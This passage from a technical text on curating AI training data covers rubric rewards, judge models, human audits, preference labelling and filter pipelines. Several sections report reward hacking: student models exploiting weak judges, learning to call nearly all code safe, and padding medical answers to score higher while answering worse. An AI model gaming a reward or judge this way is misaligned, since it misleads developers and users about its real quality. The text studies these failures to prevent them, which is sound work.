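|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names exactly five artifacts | 5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Each is from a different culture and period | 3 | yes | no | no | no |
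| Explains what is mysterious about each | 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Presents an invented artifact as real | −4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| $R_1$ | | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| $R_2$ | | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

For answer A, $R_1$ is (5 + 3 + 2 − 4)/10 and $R_2$ is (10 + 0)/14. The empty answer gets 0.29 under $R_2$ because it invents nothing. This is harmless in itself, since RL subtracts the group's mean. The two formulas rank answers in the same order except where $R_1$ cuts off at 0, which gives answer C the same score as an empty answer even though C is worse.

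The sign of a penalty is easy to get wrong. The pitfalls in the bicarbonate rubric and in a published chemistry rubric from the same project both have a weight of −1, but the first describes a fault (not mentioning the risk) and the second describes good behaviour (the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something). A judge that takes the chemistry rubric literally would deduct a point from a good answer. Gunjal and colleagues made every pitfall weight positive in their weighted sums, which corrects the chemistry rubric but makes the bicarbonate rubric reward answers that don't mention the risk. Removing the pitfalls left the student's score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because models are bad at anticipating common mistakes, but inconsistent signs may have contributed.

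The judge can also read the whole rubric and give a single grade from 1 to 10, without a formula. This method worked best in the experiments. Compared with a judge that graded without a rubric, this method raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter student by up to 31% (relative) on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

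A smaller experiment with 3,500 HealthBench prompts separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| What the judge had, besides the prompt and the student's answer | Student's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

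Scoring with a reference answer alone worked nearly as well as scoring with a rubric written without a reference, and a model given a reference wrote rubrics about as useful as those written by people. In the main experiment, though, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench answers, so the student may have partly learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The GPQA gain is smaller but doesn't have this weakness.

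### When the score rises and the answers do not improve

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by comparing several judges with a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria as met, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B did so for about 5% of each. They then trained student models with each of these two judges. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that a student newly met according to its judge and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

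The medical student model trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse on HealthBench after step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, although its training reward was still rising. The other medical student model kept improving until the end of training.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of 53,447 cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion with several parts, like the museum rubric's "different culture and period". In another 35%, it inferred something the answer never stated, and in the rest it accepted a related idea or a match in general topic. Splitting compound criteria should prevent some mistakes of the first kind.

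A better judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges given only the answers preferred the original model, while judges given the rubric preferred the trained one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of this failure to the weighted sum. After RL on medical rubrics, Qwen3-4B's score on detailed HealthBench criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

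The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. The student can therefore raise its reward more easily by mentioning many things than by making the right decision.

The proposed remedy is to group related criteria and give points only if the whole group holds. If the first, second and fourth museum criteria form one group with a weight of 12, answers A and B both fail it and score 2/14, or 0.14, while an answer with no faults scores 1. Grouping the medical criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss. Giving each group a condition that voids its points, such as delaying urgent care, brought the physicians' score to 36.8 and the detailed score to 35.0. This is still well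 below the untrained model's 54.1, although that model scored high partly by writing cautious answers that left out most of what the detailed criteria ask for. Large groups could also hinder RL, since a prompt gives no signal when every answer fails the same groups.

The damage varied by subject. Without a rubric, two judges from different developers both preferred the untrained model in medicine. In creative writing both preferred the trained one almost every time, and in science they disagreed.

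*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the student never trains on the same list twice. It also describes scoring the student with a stronger judge throughout training as a check. If the stronger judge's score falls while the training score rises, the student is exploiting the weaker judge. A constant gap between the two judges' scores may only mean that one judge is stricter. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before RL begins.

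### Giving the judge information the student lacks

A reference answer helps because the judge only has to compare two texts instead of solving the problem. Other kinds of privileged information help in the same way. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find security flaws in C and C++ code. The judge was given the public description of each flaw, the fix and the programmers' note on the fix, and it accepted only analyses that identified the real cause. The same judge filtered the teacher's answers for SFT, sorted the student's answers into preference pairs and supplied the reward for RL.

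Rewarding the student for identifying the correct cause gave steady improvement, but two simpler rewards failed. When the reward depended on naming the right type of flaw, the student learned to call nearly all code safe, because that was easier. A reward based only on whether the student correctly called the code vulnerable or safe left it worse than before RL, because many lucky guesses earned full reward.

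Li and colleagues also tried a rubric specific to each flaw:

$$R=0.4\,r_{\text{type}}+0.2\,r_{\text{place}}+0.4\,r_{\text{reason}}$$

The first term is 1 or −1, and the other two are 0, 0.5 or 1. An analysis with the right type and roughly the right place but the wrong reason gets 0.5. This made RL more efficient but required another model to write a specification for every sample.

The main test required the student to find the flaw in the original code and recognize that the repaired version no longer had it. The student's success rate rose from 7.5% to 15.0% with SFT and 21.1% with RL, close to its much larger teacher's 21.6%. The final rate was 20.9% when scored by a second judge from another developer, so the student had not just learned to produce answers that the first judge scored highly.

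A weak judge makes mistakes even when it is given the correct cause. Li and colleagues checked 400 verdicts by hand and found that GPT-4.1 mini had accepted 59 wrong analyses, most of which named a similar type of flaw but gave a false explanation. GPT-OSS-120B had made one error.

Giving the teacher the same information harmed the students' training. Teachers that knew the flaw wrote convincing analyses, but students trained on those analyses invented flaws and catalogue numbers that had nothing to do with the code. Students did about three times as well when trained on answers written without this information and accepted by the judge.

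The judge's extra information can also be a written policy. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues described in 2024, uses one to train reasoning models to follow safety rules. A model first receives prompts that include the relevant part of the safety policy, reasons about how it applies, and answers. A judge that also has the policy scores the results, and the pipeline keeps those that score well. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and run SFT on the reasoning and answers, so the student has to learn the rules. During RL, the judge scores the student's answers against the policy but doesn't see the reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning directly could teach the student to write whatever scores well.

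Here the model that writes the answers has information that the student won't have, like the teachers that were given the flaw. But the student can memorize a policy because it is the same for every prompt, whereas the cause of one flaw doesn't help with the next piece of code. Anthropic's experiment with instructions that it removed before training fits this explanation. A policy-aware judge still can't catch problems that the policy doesn't cover.

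### Choosing a scorer

A reward model suits large volumes of everyday requests where quality is partly a matter of taste and nobody can list the criteria. It is safest when selection is mild, such as choosing the best of 16 answers, and the prompts are like those in its training data.

Rubrics suit prompts with several requirements that an expert could write down, but they take far more computation. With 20,000 prompts, 16 answers to each and an average of 7.5 criteria, one pass through the data requires 2.4 million verdicts. The results with GPT-4o-mini suggest that using a cheaper judge isn't worth the savings. If each prompt has one right answer that can take many forms, a judge with a reference answer is simpler and provides much of the benefit. A policy-aware judge suits rules that apply across many prompts.

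These scorers can also supplement a checker. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining checkers for closed problems with rubrics for open ones gave better results than using either alone. It also describes maths rubrics that penalize faulty steps even when the final answer is right.

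## Where people audit and correct machine labels

Checkers, judges and reward models make mistakes, and a developer who checks one model only with another may miss the mistakes they share. People can catch some of these, but their time is expensive, so developers reserve it for a few points in the pipeline.

People first write seed tasks and principles, which determine what the data is about and what counts as a good answer. A small amount of this text shapes a lot of data. Self-Instruct used 175 seed tasks, and Constitutional AI used 16 principles. People can't use them to check whether a particular item is correct, so they also carefully label a smaller set of items. These gold labels help train and test the machine labellers. Later, people settle disputed items, where the machine label is likely to be wrong, which removes many errors per hour of work. Finally, they check a random sample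 of the finished dataset to estimate how many errors remain.

Lambert advises developers to try model feedback first and to expect to add human feedback as a pipeline grows.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor checks 300 random pairs from a dataset of 100,000 and finds no wrong labels. If the true error rate is $\epsilon$, the probability of such a clean sample is $(1-\epsilon)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

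$$\epsilon = 1-0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If an auditor checks a random sample of 300 machine-labeled items and finds no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For a sample of $n$ items with no errors, this upper limit is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 items. If the auditor finds three errors in 300 items, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but the upper limit rises to about 2.6%.

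A dataset of 10 million pairs needs no larger an audit sample than one of 100,000, but the sample limits only the average error rate across the whole dataset. If 2% of the pairs are about medicine, a random sample of 300 contains about six of them. Even if all six are correct, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate in medicine is below 39%. A more precise estimate for medicine requires a separate sample of medical pairs.

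The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. If the auditor notices only 60% of them, the same clean sample puts the limit at 1.7%.

Auditors still need the random sample even if they check disputed items. Suppose two judges disagree on 10% of the pairs, and people find that 30% of the labels on those pairs are wrong, compared with 2% on the rest. The overall error rate is then 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2%, or 4.8%. An auditor who looked only at the disputed pairs would estimate 30%, about six times the actual rate. Correcting every disputed pair would still leave wrong labels on pairs where the judges agreed, which make up 1.8% of the dataset.

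### Agreement beyond chance

Two labellers who pass most items will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two unrelated labellers with the same pass rates would reach:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two labellers each pass 85% of items, they would both pass an item by chance 72.25% of the time and both fail it 2.25% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.745. If they agree on 90% of items, kappa is (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. The same 90% would give a kappa of 0.80 if each labeller passed half the items, and about −0.05 if each passed 95%. Raw agreement rates are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different pass rates.

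An ambiguous task can produce a low kappa even when the labellers are careful. If the instructions for the interval task don't specify whether touching intervals overlap, two labellers can give the same function opposite verdicts. The developer then needs to clarify the task, because a third labeller would break the tie but leave the ambiguity in place. Labels can also be wrong when kappa is high, since both labellers may be following the same mistaken guideline.

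### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Human labels can also correct a judge's totals. Suppose people label a calibration set and find that the judge passes 95% of the good items (its sensitivity, $s$) and rejects 80% of the bad ones (its specificity, $t$). The judge then passes 65% of a new dataset. If $g$ is the true share of good items, the judge's pass rate is

$$q = g\,s+(1-g)(1-t)$$

and solving for $g$ gives the correction

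$$g=\frac{q+t-1}{s+t-1}$$

Here $g$ is 0.45/0.75, so 60% of the items are good, not 65%. The denominator is $J$ from the section on checkers, the share of good items that pass minus the share of bad items that pass. The correction divides any error in the measured pass rate by $J$, so it becomes unreliable when the judge is weak. With $J = 0.3$, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate shifts the result by more than three points.

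The calibration set adds uncertainty. If people estimated the 80% specificity from 100 bad items, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%, and the corrected share of good items would range from about 55% to 63%. Specificity can also fall on harder subjects, where bad answers are more difficult to recognize.

The correction doesn't identify the bad items. In the example, the judge passes 57 good items and 8 bad ones out of every 100, so 12% of the kept set is bad. If the developer only wants to know the quality of the kept set, having people check a random sample of it is simpler. The correction is more useful for comparing many datasets scored by the same judge without a new human audit for each.

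### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

Random checks are good for measuring errors but inefficient for fixing them. If 5% of the labels are wrong, an auditor has to read 20 pairs on average to find one error. Several projects, including *Hybrid Preferences* by Miranda and colleagues, therefore choose which pairs people see.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to find the answer pairs that GPT-4o had probably mislabelled. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the reward model trains on those labels. The pipeline then computes each training pair's score gap, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

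A reward model can find errors in its own training labels because a few wrong labels usually can't outweigh many consistent ones. A large positive gap means that the pair fits the general pattern and its label is probably right. A gap near zero means that the reward model found little to separate the answers, and a strongly negative one means that the label contradicts what it learned from the other pairs. The pipeline sorts the pairs by gap and treats them differently:

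- It reverses the labels with the most negative gaps automatically.
- It sends the next pairs in the order to people.
- It keeps GPT-4o's labels on the pairs with large positive gaps.
- It leaves some of the uncertain pairs in between out of the next round.

The next reward model trains on the kept pairs and several copies of each human label, to give the few human labels more weight. After up to five rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset. Xu and colleagues made the best use of human labels when they ran the rounds on only a quarter of the data.

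The tests used two datasets with existing human labels: HH-RLHF, which compares chat answers, and TL;DR, which compares summaries. GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels 74.7% of the time on HH-RLHF and 78.8% on TL;DR. With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF and 7% of TL;DR, the reward models reached 89.6% and 88.0% accuracy. Each of these targeted labels raised accuracy about 16 times as much as a randomly placed one on HH-RLHF and 5 times as much on TL;DR.

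How the pipeline used the human labels mattered as much as having them. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, accuracy was 75.7% after five rounds without human labels. It was 75.8% when human labels were added without duplicating them or leaving out uncertain pairs. The full method, which did both, reached 87.7%.

Xu and colleagues also trained models with DPO on the different sets of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred these models' answers to the SFT model's.

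| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly placed human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

They attribute the lead over human labels alone to leaving out noisy pairs. That may be right, but the lead is only two points on each dataset, and a model judged the outputs. A student trained partly on GPT-4o's preferences may have had an advantage with a judge that has similar preferences.

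The method is weakest against consistent errors. If GPT-4o always favours longer answers, the reward model learns this preference and gives the affected pairs large positive gaps, so they are not normally sent to people for review. As a safeguard, people check a small sample of the pairs that seem easy, less than 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100, which is enough to reveal a serious misunderstanding of the task but not an error that affects 1% or 2% of the labels.

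### Stretching human labels over millions of pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started from 40 million public preference pairs, nearly all with prompts or answers that models had written, and kept 26 million to train reward models. The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds:

```
repeat 8 times:
    train a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs
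    test it on the gold pairs
    for each gold pair:
        find similar pairs in the unlabelled pool
        (8 if the reward model got it wrong, otherwise fewer)
    language models label the new pairs,
        with similar gold pairs as examples in the prompt
    people label more gold pairs
```

If the reward model gives the human-preferred answer in a gold pair a probability $p$ above 0.5, the search returns $8(1-p)$ similar pairs, rounded up. It returns four pairs when the probability is 0.6 and one when it is 0.9, which concentrates the labelling on the kinds of pairs where the reward model is weak.

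The second stage used no new human labels. The researchers trained another reward model on the gold pairs alone. A pair kept its original label if the new model agreed with it and either the best first-stage reward model or the language models did too. People who checked random samples agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the filter's reversals. With a filter made from two older reward models, the figures were 71% and 60%. Some of the remaining disagreement over kept labels is probably a difference in taste.

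People fully verified fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million pairs in the final set, or under 2%. The true share may be less than 0.5%, because fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total.

After eight rounds, the reward model averaged 83.0 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 74.5 for a model trained without human guidance in the pipeline. In a controlled test of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data brought almost no improvement.

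These results may overstate how much a pipeline with today's judges needs people. Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models over the whole dataset. A panel of all the language models they had used, including stronger ones added near the end, averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for their best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. The panel would be far more expensive to run on millions of pairs, but its score suggests that better judges could take over some of the work people did here.

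### Giving auditors a machine's help

People also miss errors, especially in long answers and specialized subjects. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-based model called CriticGPT to point out faults in code to OpenAI's human reviewers.

To make training data for CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They were asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Knowing where the bug was made it easier to tell which critiques had found it. A reward model was trained on these rankings and then used to train CriticGPT with RL.

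CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, even though these contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For errors ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless. The quality of the clean sample of 300 items therefore depends on how good the auditor is, and checking it would take 250 hours at 50 minutes per item.

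CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Its longer critiques contained more real problems but also more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors CriticGPT's critiques as a starting point. The contractors often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

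In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, preference labels improved when annotators had help from language models and search engines. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had notes from language models on the type of task and what a good answer needs, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and LLM assistants as well. People checked a sample of 500 notes and found that the task category was right in 96.2% of cases and that the notes correctly identified whether the question was objective in 87.4%.

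People may accept the machine's judgment instead of forming their own. McAleese and colleagues warn that if the critic invents a bug, it could lead a reviewer into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. A reviewer who checks only what the critic flagged can also overlook bugs that the critic missed. Contractors rarely added comments, which is consistent with deferring to the critic, but they may have had little to add. Liu and colleagues prohibited annotators from relying entirely on LLMs and made them responsible for the final decision, but such a rule is hard to enforce.

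Auditors who defer to machine labels can also make a dataset look better than it is. Suppose 10% of the machine labels are wrong. An auditor who can't see the machine labels while judging the examples, and who notices 80% of the errors, will report an error rate of 8%. If the same auditor sees the machine labels first and notices only half of the errors, the reported rate drops to 5%. A developer can detect this by hiding the machine labels for a random part of the sample and comparing the error rates reported with and without them.

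Planting known errors, as CriticGPT's trainers did, gives a direct estimate of how many errors auditors notice. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. In the CriticGPT data, people found the inserted bugs harder to spot than the natural ones, partly because a person had already caught every natural bug in that set.

### Checking a judge against another judge

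Developers often check their judge model against a second model instead of against people. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* that relying heavily on LLMs for scoring and filtering introduces biases specific to those models. They also note that most studies measure only how well the trained student model performs, and that methods for checking the data directly are less developed.

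*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains agents to give their helper agents only the files and tools that each subtask needs. GLM-5.2 wrote the tasks, carried them out, and judged the resulting 4,413 trajectories (records of an agent's actions), passing 2,871 of them, or 65%. To test the judge, the researchers had GPT-6 Sol judge 100 random trajectories with the same instructions, and the two models agreed on 91% of the overall verdicts.

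The two models agreed more often than chance would predict. If GPT-6 Sol also passed about 65% of the sample, chance agreement would be 54.5% and kappa would be about 0.80. With 100 items, the true agreement rate is probably between 84% and 95%. Replacing GLM-5.2 with GPT-6 Sol would therefore change fairly few decisions, and *From Procedures to Permissions* accordingly describes the comparison as a measure of sensitivity to the choice of judge.

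Agreement on 91 of 100 items doesn't show how often either judge is right. Exactly one judge is wrong on each of the 9 disagreements, so their average accuracy can't be above 95.5%. It could be far lower, because both could be wrong on any of the other 91. Two judges that are each 95% accurate and err independently would agree on about 91% of items. Two judges that are each only 80% accurate would also agree on 91% if they were both wrong on the same 15.5% of items and each wrong alone on another 4.5%.

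The overall figure also obscures how often the judges agree on rarer failures. The judge found file-access violations in only 129 trajectories, about 3% of the total, so a random sample of 100 would contain about three. Even if the judges disagreed on all of these, overall agreement could still be 91%. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about file-access violations, the failure most relevant to the dataset's purpose.

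Students trained on randomly selected trajectories did worse than students trained on those that passed the judge, which is some indirect evidence that the judge's choices were useful. This comparison shows that the filter was better than chance, but it doesn't measure how many bad trajectories the filter let through. If GLM-5.2 had the sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.80 from the earlier example, about 350 of the 2,871 kept trajectories would be bad.

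When two judges disagree, human labels can show which one is at fault. In the project on security flaws, people checked labels by hand and found that GPT-4.1 mini was unreliable and GPT-OSS-120B was accurate. An agreement rate between the two would have shown only that they differed. For the agent trajectories, checking 300 of the kept ones by hand would measure the share of bad ones to within about 4 percentage points, provided the reviewers could recognize a bad trajectory.

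## Combining the checks into one pipeline

Every check lets some bad items through and rejects some good ones, so developers run several in a row. *Olmo 3* documents one such pipeline in unusual detail, because its developers at the Allen Institute for AI released the data and filter scripts along with the models. They trained their 7-billion-parameter thinking model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, on about 2.3 million SFT examples, then on preference pairs, and then with RL on about 105,000 prompts.

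### From prompts to SFT examples

The developers took most of their prompts from public datasets. They reused the complete answers in OpenThoughts 3. Where an answer had been cut off at the 16,000-token limit, they had the original model, QwQ-32B, answer again with a limit of 32,000. They discarded any answer that was still incomplete.

The developers had QwQ-32B write up to 16 answers to each prompt in their own set of Python problems, and kept those that passed tests from GPT-4.1. The answers they kept make up about 467,000 examples, a fifth of the SFT set.

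A series of filters then removes:

1. prompts with unclear or non-commercial licences
2. empty or truncated answers
3. code that fails its tests, answers that break a constraint in the prompt, and chats tagged as unsafe
4. mentions of other AI developers or of knowledge cut-off dates, which could teach the student to give a false account of itself
5. answers that repeat a sentence or paragraph at least 10 times, or a phrase at least 50 times
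6. answers in which at least 5% of the characters are Chinese

The pipeline checks licences first because the other checks are wasted on a prompt the developers can't use. It removes truncated answers before running the tests because those answers may not contain a complete program. The last three filters only search text, so ordering the checks strictly by compute would put them before the tests. Moving them would make little difference, since they remove only a few per cent of most sources and would save few test runs.

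The filters removed very different shares of each source. They removed 3.3% of the 1.2 million OpenThoughts 3 answers, nearly all because they were truncated. They removed 51% of the 75,000 newly added conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats between users and chatbots, mostly at the third step. The number of answers to prompts with explicit constraints fell from 286,003 to 135,851. The other listed filters removed less than 2% of these answers, so the constraint checkers probably caused the rest of the drop.

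The developers also sorted prompts by topic. They removed requests that a text model can't fulfil, such as generating an image, and thinned out simple greetings. They judged the benefit by trying the model out informally.

### Mixing and decontamination

Clean data can still make a student model worse at some tasks, so the developers next tested what each source contributed. They took a base mix of 100,000 OpenThoughts 3 examples, added up to 100,000 from one other source, and trained a model on each combination. The table shows some of the results.

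| Training data | Average of nine benchmarks | Instruction following (IFEval) | One coding benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 39.2 | 35.7 | 35.4 |
| Base plus persona prompts with constraints | 45.9 | 70.4 | 25.0 |
| Base plus SYNTHETIC-2 (verified reasoning answers) | 47.3 | 53.4 | 39.6 |
| Base with its code replaced by the new Python answers | 36.9 | 29.4 | 30.5 |

The persona prompts nearly doubled the IFEval score but lowered the coding score by ten points. Each source helped on at least one benchmark, so the developers kept some of each. The comparison favours added sources, because those mixes could have twice as many examples as the base. The Python answers that had passed GPT-4.1's tests did worse on most benchmarks than the code they replaced. They also came from different prompts, so this result is weak evidence about the test filter.

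The last step is decontamination, which removes training items that overlap with benchmarks. A student model that has trained on the test questions can score well without being more capable. The developers listed every eight-word sequence in each test item and removed any training item that contained at least half of one test item's sequences. To avoid false alarms, they ignored stock phrases and, in maths, sequences made mostly of single symbols. Because this check runs last, it covers every item, including prompts that a model has rewritten.

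A 30-word question has 23 eight-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle breaks eight of them, but the other 15 (65%) still match, so the check removes the copy. Changing two words at least eight places apart can break 16, which leaves only 7 (30%) that match, and the copy passes. The check therefore catches copied questions but misses many paraphrases, which language models produce easily.

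### Preference pairs and RL prompts

The 200,000 preference pairs come from delta learning. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, so no judge was needed. The developers filtered the chosen answers by topic and for mentions of other models. They did not filter the rejected answers, since a mistake in one may make the contrast more useful.

More pairs do not always help. In tests on a version of Olmo 3 that answers without written reasoning, scores on two benchmarks peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. The developers therefore tuned the size of the dataset like any other training setting, and trained the 7-billion-parameter thinking model on 150,000 pairs.

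For the version without reasoning, the developers also had GPT-4.1 judge answers from about 20 models. These pairs at first averaged 55.4, against 55.5 for the data for Olmo 2, probably because most of the models were so good that the two answers in a pair differed little. The average rose to 57.4 when the developers included two weak models in every group of four and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. Adding delta-learning pairs raised it to 60.4, compared with 57.6 for delta-learning pairs alone. More than two thirds of that last gain came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

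RL prompts are filtered the most selectively, and a bad prompt also wastes the most compute at this stage. The model writes eight long answers each time it is given a prompt, and for the 7-billion-parameter model, generating answers took about 14 times as much compute as the training updates.

Some coding problems came with tests. For the others, GPT-4.1 rewrote the problem to specify the form of the input and output, then wrote a solution and a set of tests. The developers ran the solution against the tests. They kept the problem if the solution passed more than 80% of them, and deleted the tests it failed.

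This removes problems where GPT-4.1's solution fails many of its tests, but when the solution fails only a few, the pipeline treats the solution as correct and deletes those tests. Suppose GPT-4.1's function for merging intervals has the nested-interval bug, and one of its ten tests correctly covers a nested interval. The function passes the other nine tests, so the pipeline keeps the problem and deletes the only test that exposes the bug.

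For some chat prompts, a small model wrote eight answers to each, and the developers measured how many words these shared with a reference answer. They dropped prompts with very little overlap, which were often noisy or too hard, and prompts with a lot of overlap. They also limited each role-play character to ten prompts, after finding that a character called Natsuki appeared 1,284 times in a set of 57,819 prompts.

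The student then attempted each prompt eight times, and the developers removed any prompt it solved at least six times (more than 62.5% of attempts). They did this after DPO because solve rates depend on the model, and RL would start from the model DPO produced. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the true solve rate. If the attempts are independent, the rule removes 96% of prompts with a true solve rate of 0.9, 68% of those at 0.75 and 14% of those at 0.5.

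The exact checkpoint used to measure solve rates may not matter much. The SFT model learned about equally well in RL whether the prompts were filtered with its own solve rates or the DPO model's.

This rule keeps prompts that the student never solves, including any that are broken. During RL, the developers discard any group of answers that all got the same reward, so these prompts rarely affect training directly. But the model still has to write eight answers each time one of these prompts comes up.

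The final mix had about 30,000 maths prompts, the same number of instruction-following prompts, and somewhat fewer code and chat prompts. When the developers trained on instruction-following prompts alone, IFEval scores rose but scores on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, fell. Training on the mix raised IFEval scores without lowering AlpacaEval scores.

The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1 across ten benchmarks after SFT, 72.7 after DPO and 74.1 after a further 1,000 steps of RL. These figures come from single runs and measure each stage as a whole, so they don't show how much any one filter contributed.

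### Which check goes first

If two filters each judge items one at a time, the same items survive in either order, and the order affects only the cost. Suppose filter A costs $c_A$ per item and rejects a share $r_A$, filter B costs $c_B$ and rejects $r_B$, and their rejections are independent. Running A first costs $c_A+(1-r_A)c_B$ per item, and running B first costs $c_B+(1-r_B)c_A$. A should go first if

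$$\frac{c_A}{r_A}<\frac{c_B}{r_B}$$

Filters run in order of cost per rejected item, starting with the lowest. This usually means rules and programs, then model judges, then people.

In *CRAFT*, Kolekar, Sisman and colleagues (2026) used this order to train an agent for Amazon that answers questions about advertising data by writing code. Teacher models generated more than 100,000 trajectories, each with a plan and code, and three filters cut these to 15,100. The table uses the rounded counts.

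| Filter | What it removes | Trajectories checked | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the code | Errors, failed API calls, timeouts | 100,000 | 42,100 | 42% |
| Check the output | Empty results, missing metrics | 57,900 | 20,500 | 35% |
| LLM judges | Mismatches between request, plan and code | 37,400 | 22,300 | 60% |

If each run of the code cost 0.1 cents and each judgement cost 1 cent, the runs would cost 100 dollars in total and the judgements 374. Judging first would raise the cost of judging to 1,000 dollars. Kolekar and colleagues also give another reason for running the code first, that every plan the judges see already has working code.

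The judges rejected 60% of the trajectories that ran and returned the requested metrics, so working code is weak evidence that the agent answered the right question. However, some of the 22,300 rejected trajectories may be good. To find out, people would have to check a sample of the rejected trajectories as well as the kept ones.

That requires a record of what each filter rejected. CuratorKIT, an open-source library for data pipelines (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), saves every rejected item with the name of the filter and a reason, such as a low score. The library also uses a small classifier to reduce the number of texts that an LLM judge has to check for toxicity. The classifier passes texts that score below 0.1 and rejects those above 0.5, and the judge checks only the texts in between. CuratorKIT checks for passwords and access keys before it sends any text to a model,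 which also keeps these secrets from outside providers.

The order of the steps can change the result when a step depends on the whole pool. If deduplication runs before the quality filter, it may keep the worse of two similar items, which the filter then rejects, so both are lost. If a developer wants 30% medical items and at most 10,000 items in total, applying the limit first could leave too few medical ones. CuratorKIT balances the categories before it applies the limit.

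### Stopping a bad answer early

Running some checks during generation saves tokens, because bad attempts can be stopped early. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a model writes a maths problem, then the first part of a solution, then the rest. After each step, simple rules check for wrong arithmetic, bad formatting and signs of invented content, and a failure ends the attempt. LLM judges and people check only the finished solutions.

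If step $t$ takes $\Delta c_t$ tokens, the average saving per attempt is

$$\sum_t \Delta c_t \cdot P(\text{stopped before step } t)$$

Suppose the problem takes 100 tokens and each half of the solution takes 400. If the rules stop 20% of attempts after the problem and another 30% after the first half, the average saving per attempt is 0.2 × 400 + 0.5 × 400 = 280 of 900 tokens, or 31%. Chowdhury and colleagues report savings of 11% to 77% with five small models on seven benchmarks.

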